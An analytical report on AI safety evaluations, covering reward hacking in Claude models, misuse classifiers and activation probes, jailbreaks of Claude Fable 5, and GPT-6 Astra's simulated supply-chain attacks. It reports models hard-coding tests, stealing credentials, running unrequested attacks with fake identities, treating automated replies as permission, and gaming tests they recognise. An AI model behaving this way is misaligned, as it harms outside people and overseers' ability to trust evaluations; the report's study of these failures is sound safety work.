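Several comparisons changed. On the original impossible tasks with minimal instructions, Opus 4 cheated 27 percentage points less often than Sonnet 3.7, but on the revised tasks the two models cheated equally often. If each model made 40 attempts, chance could account for a difference of about 16 points, so the new set-up probably caused part of the change. Anthropic found that elements of Claude Code had discouraged cheating, and removing them affected Opus 4 far more than Sonnet 3.7. Much of the improvement in May 2025 may therefore have come from Opus 4 responding better to those elements. People who used Opus 4 in Claude Code still benefited, but those who built their own tools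 might not have.

Whether Opus 4.1 regressed from Opus 4 also depends on the test. In August 2025 Anthropic reported "slight regressions" and thought the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use. Four of its six original measures had risen, by 1 to 3 points each. On the revised tests, hard-coding on the difficult problems fell slightly, but cheating against instructions rose from 30% to 45%, a larger change that a tester looking only for a repeat of August's finding would miss.

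An error in the original test could have produced a false regression too. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible tasks when told not to, then corrected this to 19%. Compared with the uncorrected figure, Opus 4.1's 18% would have looked like a more than threefold increase. The caption under the corrected table still describes Opus 4 as the best model in this condition, although Sonnet 4 cheated much less often according to the new figures.

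The large fall in hard-coding appears in both versions of the test. Sonnet 3.7 hard-coded far more often than any Claude 4 model, as measured by both the classifier and the hidden tests. On the revised problems, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had hard-coding rates between 0% and 1%. The agreement between the two methods is important because Anthropic used similar classifiers to monitor training, and a model might learn to get past them, whereas a program that works on hidden cases is harder to fake.

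But this part of the suite favours newer models, because Anthropic picked problems that older models had cheated on and drew them from its training tasks, where it was working to stop that behaviour. The reward hacking rate in one training environment also favours them. It is the only measure whose published figures did not change when Anthropic revised the suite. The rate fell from 54% for Sonnet 3.7 to 10% for Opus 4.1 and 2% for Sonnet 4.5, but like the results on the picked problems, this mainly shows that Anthropic fixed a known problem.

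The improvement is smaller on the impossible tasks. On the revised test with minimal instructions, the rates were 85% for Opus 4, 80% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. When Anthropic asked the models not to hard-code, the rates were 30%, 45% and 35%, which shows no sign of progress in the Opus line over those six months. In the Sonnet line, from 3.7 to 4 to 4.5, the rates fell from 85% to 70% to 53% with minimal instructions, and from 85% to 28% to 20% when the models were asked not to hard-code.

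Averages hide this difference. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as roughly twice as good as the Claude 4 models across its tests. By Opus 4.5, the five published rates added up to 91 percentage points, 90 of which came from the impossible tasks, so an average of the rates measured almost nothing but that test.

The suite may also miss newer forms of cheating. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 more often wrote tests that checked a stand-in instead of the real program, or worked around a bug instead of fixing it. The model could also be overconfident about its code, and Anthropic had no reliable test for this. To learn whether cheating has declined or only changed form, Anthropic would need to add tests for these behaviours and run them on the older models as well.

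## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: whether misuse classifiers carry over to a new model

Developers can keep their misuse classifiers when they replace a model, but how well the classifiers work with the new model depends on their input. A text classifier can run with any model, but it may become less accurate if the new model's text differs in style. An activation classifier takes one model's internal states as input, so the developer has to retrain it for a new model or show that it still works. Anthropic and OpenAI both use text and activation classifiers together.

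### Text classifiers and the models they guard

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. An input classifier checked the user's prompt, and an output classifier checked the answer while the model was writing it. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permissible content. When the list changes, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without modifying the model they protect.

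The input classifier depends little on the model it guards, because a prompt is the same text whichever model receives it. The output classifier depends more on the model, because it can mislabel answers written in a new style. For instance, if its training examples gave dangerous instructions as numbered steps, it may miss the same information in terse notes. The developer can check for this by having the old and new models answer the same prompts and comparing the classifier's errors on each set of answers.

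*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some answers looked harmless by themselves and were harmful only in combination with the request. It replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Attacks that worked on more than five of the eight counted as high-risk vulnerabilities. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. With so few found, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally robust.

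The classifiers also guarded different models: the old classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the 2025 paper found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. They may be right, but a developer who moves a classifier to a new model relies on the same assumption and should test it. Attacking all four pairings of model and classifier would show how much each contributes to robustness.

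The guarded model also affects how much an attacker gains from getting past the classifier. Disguising a request or an answer usually makes the model perform worse. Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one kind of disguise and 32.3% under another. A more capable successor might keep more of its ability under the same disguises. Each successful attack would then give the attacker better help, even if the classifier missed no more attacks than before.

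Some attacks barely reduce a model's performance. OpenAI searched automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

### Cheaper classifiers that read the model's activations

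Text classifiers are expensive to run because they are language models. Anthropic's 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and the exchange classifier cost about 50% more than that system. Cunningham and colleagues first cut this cost by having a small classifier check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. Experts outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most forbidden requests in a field) for this version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

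Activation classifiers save more because the guarded model has already computed the numbers they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper on Google's models, also treats this efficiency as the main attraction. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the model's activations at one layer by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

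Here *x* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights, *d* for the number of activations and *b* for a constant. A high score indicates harmful content. During training, Anthropic averages the scores over several consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word doesn't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

In Anthropic's final design, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a text classifier. This design used less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38% that the 2025 system refused. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got answers to all eight questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give.

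OpenAI uses its activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Terra, a cheaper model, but not on Luna, the cheapest of the three. It describes its reasoning monitor, the slower model that makes the final decision, as comparable to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI reports that the complete system has a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, but it publishes no matching figures for GPT-5.5, no false-alarm rate and no separate result for Luna. Readers therefore can't check whether protection changed between versions or differs between the three models.

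### Whether an activation classifier works on a successor

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four open-weight base models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. He then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving from the base model to either of the later models changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the prompt collection used to train the probes, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

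The probes kept working even though the successors represented harm somewhat differently. The direction from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones turned by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor. A probe responds only to differences along its own direction. If turning were the only change, the probe would keep a share of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 for 35 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation.

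This is good evidence that a probe can still work after a round of further training, but a transferred probe can still fail in several ways. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a classifier also needs a threshold for blocking. Suppose three harmful prompts score 6, 7 and 8, three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the system blocks anything above 5.5. If every score is 2 points lower on the new model, the AUC is still perfect, but the system misses two of the three harmful prompts. A developer who reuses a probe therefore has to reset the threshold using labelled examples run on the new model.

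The successors in the study also shared their predecessor's base model, which a new generation usually doesn't. A probe has one weight for each activation, so a probe for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations per layer, can't run on Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120. The study also didn't include any attempts to fool the probes. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a probe may be a poor filter even if it transfers very well.

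*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a much larger loss. Probes that scored about 0.97 on chat models fell to 0.717 on base Mistral and 0.700 on base Llama. This doesn't contradict Tsatsos, because these probes were applied to answers instead of prompts, and moving from a chat model back to its base reverses a normal update. One possible explanation is that safety training creates some of the signals a probe uses. If so, changing the safety training could weaken a probe even when the base model stays the same.

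A change in what users ask can also hurt a misuse classifier's performance more than a change of model. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) kept the models fixed and tested five probes on a harder set of paired prompts. Their AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. Within a pair, the probes still ranked the two prompts correctly 83% to 93% of the time, but scores from different pairs overlapped too much for one threshold to work well. A more capable model is likely to attract longer and more technical requests, so developers should recheck a probe on the new model's traffic even if it passes on the old test set.

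After a minor update that keeps the base model, the developer can compare the old probe with a new one trained on the successor, as Tsatsos did, and keep the old one if it performs as well. Retraining is the safer default for a new model generation.

### How small losses multiply

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model fails to refuse and the classifier then fails to catch it. The two failure rates multiply, so moderate losses in both layers can add up to a large one. With invented figures:

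| | Attacks the model refuses | Share of the rest that the classifier catches | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 90% | 0.5% |
| New model, classifier works as before | 85% | 90% | 1.5% |
| New model, classifier also less accurate | 85% | 80% | 3.0% |

Each layer has lost 10 percentage points, but six times as many attacks succeed. To bring the success rate back to 0.5% with a model that refuses 85% of attacks, the classifier would have to catch 96.7% of the rest.

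The catch rate in this calculation applies only to attacks that have already got past the model. Those attacks are probably better disguised than average, so the classifier may do worse on them. If it catches 90% of all attacks but only 60% of those the old model fails to refuse, 2% of attacks succeed instead of 0.5%. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make the two layers less likely to fail on the same attacks. A new model version could still change how often both layers fail on the same attack, even if each layer's average score stayed the same.

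OpenAI's published scores allow only a rough version of this calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe-risk biology requests, and the monitor missed 5.2% of harmful biology cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of about 0.3%, but the true rate could be quite different because OpenAI tested the model and the monitor on different examples. Testers have to attack the complete system to measure the combined rate.

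### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5, which has more classifiers, went to the public. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

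Fable 5 inherited the classifiers against harmful uses of chemistry and biology that had protected all of Anthropic's recent frontier models. Anthropic lists Fable 5's other classifiers as new, covering cybersecurity, a wider range of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building frontier AI. An inherited classifier can remain accurate but cover too little, because a more capable model can be dangerous on more subjects. Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, Fable 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

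Before the release, the complete system resisted attack much better than its predecessor. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, on mostly simple hacking tasks. A public bug bounty of about 100,000 attempts produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. Because these evaluations tested the model and its classifiers together, they don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

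On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

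Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor and previously known. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than hacking help in general. The company also objected that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls US directive a 'misunderstanding', works to restore AI*.

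Anthropic later gave two reasons for its view. First, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Second, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A weak attack may get some of these requests past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic considers the Amazon technique an attack of this kind.

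The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that this demonstration gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have achieved on harder targets, where only Fable 5 would have had the necessary skill. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so the public has mostly heard Anthropic's account. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

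To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

The 99% applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier resists others. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The cyber classifiers were new with Fable 5, so the bypass wasn't a regression in an inherited safeguard. It is better evidence that thousands of hours of testing can miss a bypass that outsiders then find within days.

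SecurityWeek reported another claim that Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Anthropic replied that its classifiers are separate from the model, so bypassing the model's refusals doesn't disable them. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs. When a product can pass requests to another model, testers need to record which model wrote each answer, or they may attribute a predecessor's failures to the new version.

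### Changing the classifier but not the model

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards again in August without releasing a new model version. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. It then rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, consulted experts and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

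Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but it gives no miss rate before or after the change. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient boundary. A developer that runs its regression suite only on new weights would not have tested this update or July's. The suite should run whenever a classifier or its threshold changes.

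The model that handles blocked requests can change too. In June, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August those about biology went to its more capable successor, Opus 5. Replacing this model can make the answers users receive safer or less safe, even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stay the same. Anthropic says that Opus 5 can't give malicious users as much biological help as Fable 5, but testers would need to send it the blocked requests to see how much help it gives.

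A later policy change makes the false-alarm figures harder to compare. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. If, for example, 40% of the earlier false alarms had been requests to find vulnerabilities, allowing those requests would account for 40 of the 60 percentage points, and better accuracy for only the other 20.

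The same change affects old regression tests. In June, the Amazon researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. A test based on their report that requires every such request to fail would now record Anthropic's intended change as a regression. Yoo and Harman would call such a test obsolete. Anthropic could keep the exploit part and update the expected result for the rest.

### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

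Attack success rates say little about the skill and time behind each attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, gives three comparisons:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
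| Two kinds of harm, same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful content) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The newer model took about 40 times as long to break as the older one, but the institute has broken every model it has tried. Davies calls time a rough measure. The experts broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes they took don't include the work of inventing it. Attackers also improve with practice. OpenAI's outside testers, for example, carry knowledge from one launch to the next, so a successor with equally good safeguards might fall sooner than its predecessor. To compare two versions fairly, the institute would need similarly experienced teams to attack both over the same period.

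Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' effort, such as adding classifiers and training models specifically to resist attack, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition, models with higher scores on a science test were only slightly more robust, and capability accounted for about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). This shows that capability predicts robustness poorly, but it doesn't measure effort. Comparing kinds of harm within a single model gives better evidence, because the model's intelligence stays the same. One model took about 30 times longer to break on biological misuse, where the company had invested in protection, though part of the gap might reflect how hard it is to get usable biology answers.

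If Davies is right, a developer can't assume that greater capability alone will make a successor more resistant to attack, or that strong protection in biology will extend to other subjects. The institute's later work on GPT-5.6 is consistent with this. Despite OpenAI's new activation classifiers, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had given the testers more help than a real attacker would get, including the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, so these times aren't comparable with those in the talk. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

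## GPT-6 Astra: better by its developer's tests, worse by an outside one

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI, Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct in simulated coding work. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers had kept finding ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards, reported that in a different simulation Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

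OpenAI distinguishes between the risk that malicious people could use such a model to cause serious cyber harm and the risk that the model could cause it by taking unauthorised action itself. A model can get safer in one respect and more dangerous in the other, because refusing a criminal's request is different from staying within an honest user's instructions. OpenAI reported improvement in both, but AISI's study contradicts only the claim about unauthorised action.

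### Old jailbreaks and new ones

OpenAI tested Astra's biology and cyber safeguards by replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, trying systematic variations of them, and searching automatically for new methods. These tests covered the model and its classifiers together. OpenAI reports "no material regressions" on the old jailbreaks. It applied the old cyber jailbreaks and their variations to ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve turning known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, and none produced an exploit that met its criteria. The system card doesn't give the number of jailbreaks replayed or the size of regression that would count as material.

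Old attacks may fail on a new model simply because they were tuned to another, so the search for new methods was the harder test. It found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. One measured part of the search took about 200,000 GPU-hours, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls the new figure a partial count and says its automated attackers have become more efficient, so the drop doesn't show that Astra got less scrutiny. Four private red-teaming companies also looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the task, but found none that did both.

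OpenAI also ran a fixed set of attack prompts against the model with the outer safeguards off. The table gives the share of attacks that each version withstood.

| Fixed jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate risk | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe risk | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
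| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The gains are too large to be chance. On the cyber prompts, OpenAI's 95% interval is 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. The widths of the intervals suggest about 400 prompts in each category. But some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, which OpenAI designed to beat earlier GPT models. The choice of prompts may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only half as many high-risk biology attacks as GPT-5.5, which would otherwise look like a regression.

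Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had not used in training. The card gives no separate score for that half, but even if it contained all of Astra's cyber failures, Astra would have withstood 83% of those attacks. So Astra had learned more than how to recognise the attacks it trained on, although the test attacks were aimed at its predecessors.

The multi-turn test avoids this problem. Its attackers read the model's answers and change their approach, so each version faces attacks adapted to it. OpenAI plots the worst-case score against the number of attempts and reports that Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. This result is better evidence of general resistance than the larger gains in the table.

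An outside tester also found Astra more resistant to misuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent both models requests it thought they should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 66.2%. But Astra answered only 95.3% of SecureBio's harmless requests, down from 99%.

Cyber behaviour without a jailbreak hardly changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. On conversations from real use, Astra scored 0.970 and Sol 0.983, where 1 is perfectly safe. On OpenAI's more realistic set of simulated agent tasks, Astra scored 0.997 and Sol 0.985.

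### Replaying past work on a new model

To estimate how often Astra would misbehave when nobody was attacking it, OpenAI again used deployment simulation. The company's employees use Codex, its coding agent, for their daily work, which leaves a large record of real tasks. The simulation has four steps:

1. OpenAI selects past tasks in which the agent used at least one tool and for which it can restore the conversation and the files.
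2. It keeps everything before the agent's final turn, then has each model produce its own final turn, which may include many actions.
3. Another language model plays the part of the tools and makes up their replies. It can run code in a reconstructed copy of the files to make these replies more accurate.
4. A monitor assigns each result a category of misconduct, if any, and a severity from 0 to 4.

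Severity 3 covers actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means the action is part of a broader harmful plan.

| 54,218 matched tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

That is 53% fewer serious flags. A rough calculation that treats the flags as independent puts the true reduction between 30% and 70%. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one serious case, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

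The method gives both versions the same tasks, all of which people needed done. This is a clear advantage over monitoring two versions in live use, where people may give the newer model harder work.

Only the last turn is new, so the simulation can't show how a conversation would have gone if Astra had been in it from the beginning. OpenAI's employees may also use the agent differently than its customers do. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated results. The judge mistook Astra's simulated result for the real one 42.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%.

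The monitor judges the model by its written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's violations. But this would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's serious violations less than half as often as Sol's.

### An attack that nobody requested

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. For example, an attacker might slip malicious code into a free software library and wait for others to install it. AISI designed its test after AI models tried this on real open-source projects.

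AISI had also seen unrequested attacks in its own work. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

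The new test reproduces that kind of situation without the danger. The model gets a difficult hacking challenge and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, a summary of earlier failed attempts. The test is made to look as if internet access was left on by accident, but there is no network, and other language models write every reply the model receives. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

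In the successful attacks, Astra picked a piece of outside software and wrote malicious code for it. It then invented contributors, had them submit harmless improvements to build trust, and used fake accounts to post comments supporting the malicious change until a simulated reviewer accepted it. Some comments argued against accurate security reviews.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI likewise reports more frequent attack activity than in previous OpenAI models. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but also some larger numbers. Even with 48 runs each, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between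 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 1% of the time. With that few runs, though, the increase from 0 attacks by GPT-5.5 to 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance.

OpenAI had published AISI's early results in Astra's system card. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra made supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The published accounts don't explain why the later rate was higher, at 29.2%, so the ranking of the three models is more informative than any single rate.

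Astra also asked for permission, which its predecessors never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI says in the card that Astra is still better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its own tests doesn't prove the model will follow every restriction elsewhere. The security company Socket had made a similar point in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

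### Why the results disagree

OpenAI also switched its safeguards off, so the missing classifiers can't explain the disagreement. The OpenAI test most similar to AISI's also used very difficult hacking problems. OpenAI created it after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Each problem had a secret string to capture, and OpenAI hid a second copy in a nearby system that was easier to break into but wasn't part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's test, Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

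The classifiers matter more to what the finding means for customers, because they might block an attack in the product that Astra attempts in the bare simulation. But AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring, which may also be necessary, could become less reliable as models improve at escaping or evading them.

Differences between the tasks are a better explanation. In several of OpenAI's tests, the model meets an explicit barrier. After an access error or a content warning, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In AISI's test the barrier was mostly unstated, and stating it more clearly cut Astra's early attack rate from 12% to 0.4%. Astra may therefore be better than its predecessor at obeying stated limits but worse at inferring unstated ones.

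The decoy test doesn't fit this neatly, since nobody told the models to leave the decoy alone. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Stealing an answer from the test's machinery is more like ordinary cheating than deceiving a volunteer programmer is, so the training may have carried over to the stealing but not to the deception. This is a guess, and testing it would take more scenarios of both kinds.

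The same tester can get different results on different tasks. The Decoder reports another AISI study, which counted shortcuts and forbidden actions in hacking exercises. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so the rate barely changed. Neither that study nor OpenAI's decoy test would have predicted the supply-chain result.

Astra's greater ability probably accounts for some of the gap. The rate AISI measured is a product of two others:

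share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model starts one × share of those that succeed

If both models started an attack in 30% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by finishing 97% of its attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol would reach 6.3% by finishing 21%. The older model would then be just as willing to attack but less competent. Astra is certainly better at hacking. In December 2026 AISI reported results on a simulated company network with strong defences, again with safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

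Greater ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, including creating fake identities, which suggests that it also started more attacks. Counts for each stage of the attack would settle the question. The answer makes little difference to someone whose software gets infected, but OpenAI could use it to work out where the fault arose. Something in Astra's training made it worse if it became more willing to attack, but if it only became more able, GPT-5.6 Sol already had the fault and scored low because it was less capable of carrying out attacks.

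Ability can't explain Astra's better result in the decoy test. The decoys were about as hard as the easier problems in the set, so Astra could easily have solved them. It solved the real problems in only 1.3% of runs, so the temptation remained in nearly all of them.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a new version look safer when its behaviour hasn't improved. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, *u* its rate of violations when it doesn't, and *r* its rate when it does. Then

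measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *r*

In this invented example, two versions behave identically except that the newer one recognises tests more often:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | 10% | 50% |
| Violations when it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| Violations when it does | 1% | 1% |
| Measured rate | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Rate in real use | 10% | 10% |

A developer would report a 40% improvement even though users would see none. Running more tests wouldn't help, because they would contain the same error.

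In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too small to explain Astra's 53% lower count of serious flags on its own. Even if neither model ever misbehaved when aware and both behaved identically otherwise, the extra awareness would lower the count by only about 7%.

The effect could be larger if Astra mainly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags in the rest. On 22 September OpenAI added results for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and 37% fewer after the same kind of exclusion. Stated awareness is therefore probably not the main cause of the improvement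 in this simulation. However, a model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and this check can't exclude those cases.

Awareness was far more common in artificial scenarios. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. The figure rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo has no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's direct predecessor, because it couldn't see that model's reasoning. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

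The test awareness that Astra stated probably doesn't explain so large a drop. If Astra recognised the test half the time and behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol the rest of the time, it should still have falsified labels in about 18% of runs. But Astra may have recognised the test more often in that scenario, or often recognised it without saying so. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates weren't substantial evidence either way, because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days.

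OpenAI has since tried to separate noticing a test from acting on it. Its 9 September revision defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how the work will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" as the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. Astra's rates were higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in some tests and lower in others. Both models metagamed a lot in the decoy test. Astra mostly reasoned about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the decoy was built.

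A monitor classifies cases as oversight gaming based on the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this can't prove what caused the behaviour, since the reasoning may refer to a test that had no effect on what the model did.

In AISI's study, awareness could have made Astra look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes pointed to real inaccuracies in the simulation. A model may attack more often when it thinks the victims are imaginary, which would make *r* higher than *u*. If Astra recognised the simulation in half its runs and attacked in 55% of those but only 3% of the others, the measured rate would be 29%, close to AISI's result.

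AISI called this the main limitation of its results, and had begun follow-up experiments by the time OpenAI published the card. It doesn't treat the possibility as reassuring, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting on real targets. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still attack a real target by mistake. In its September report, AISI concluded from the transcripts and the earlier incidents that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

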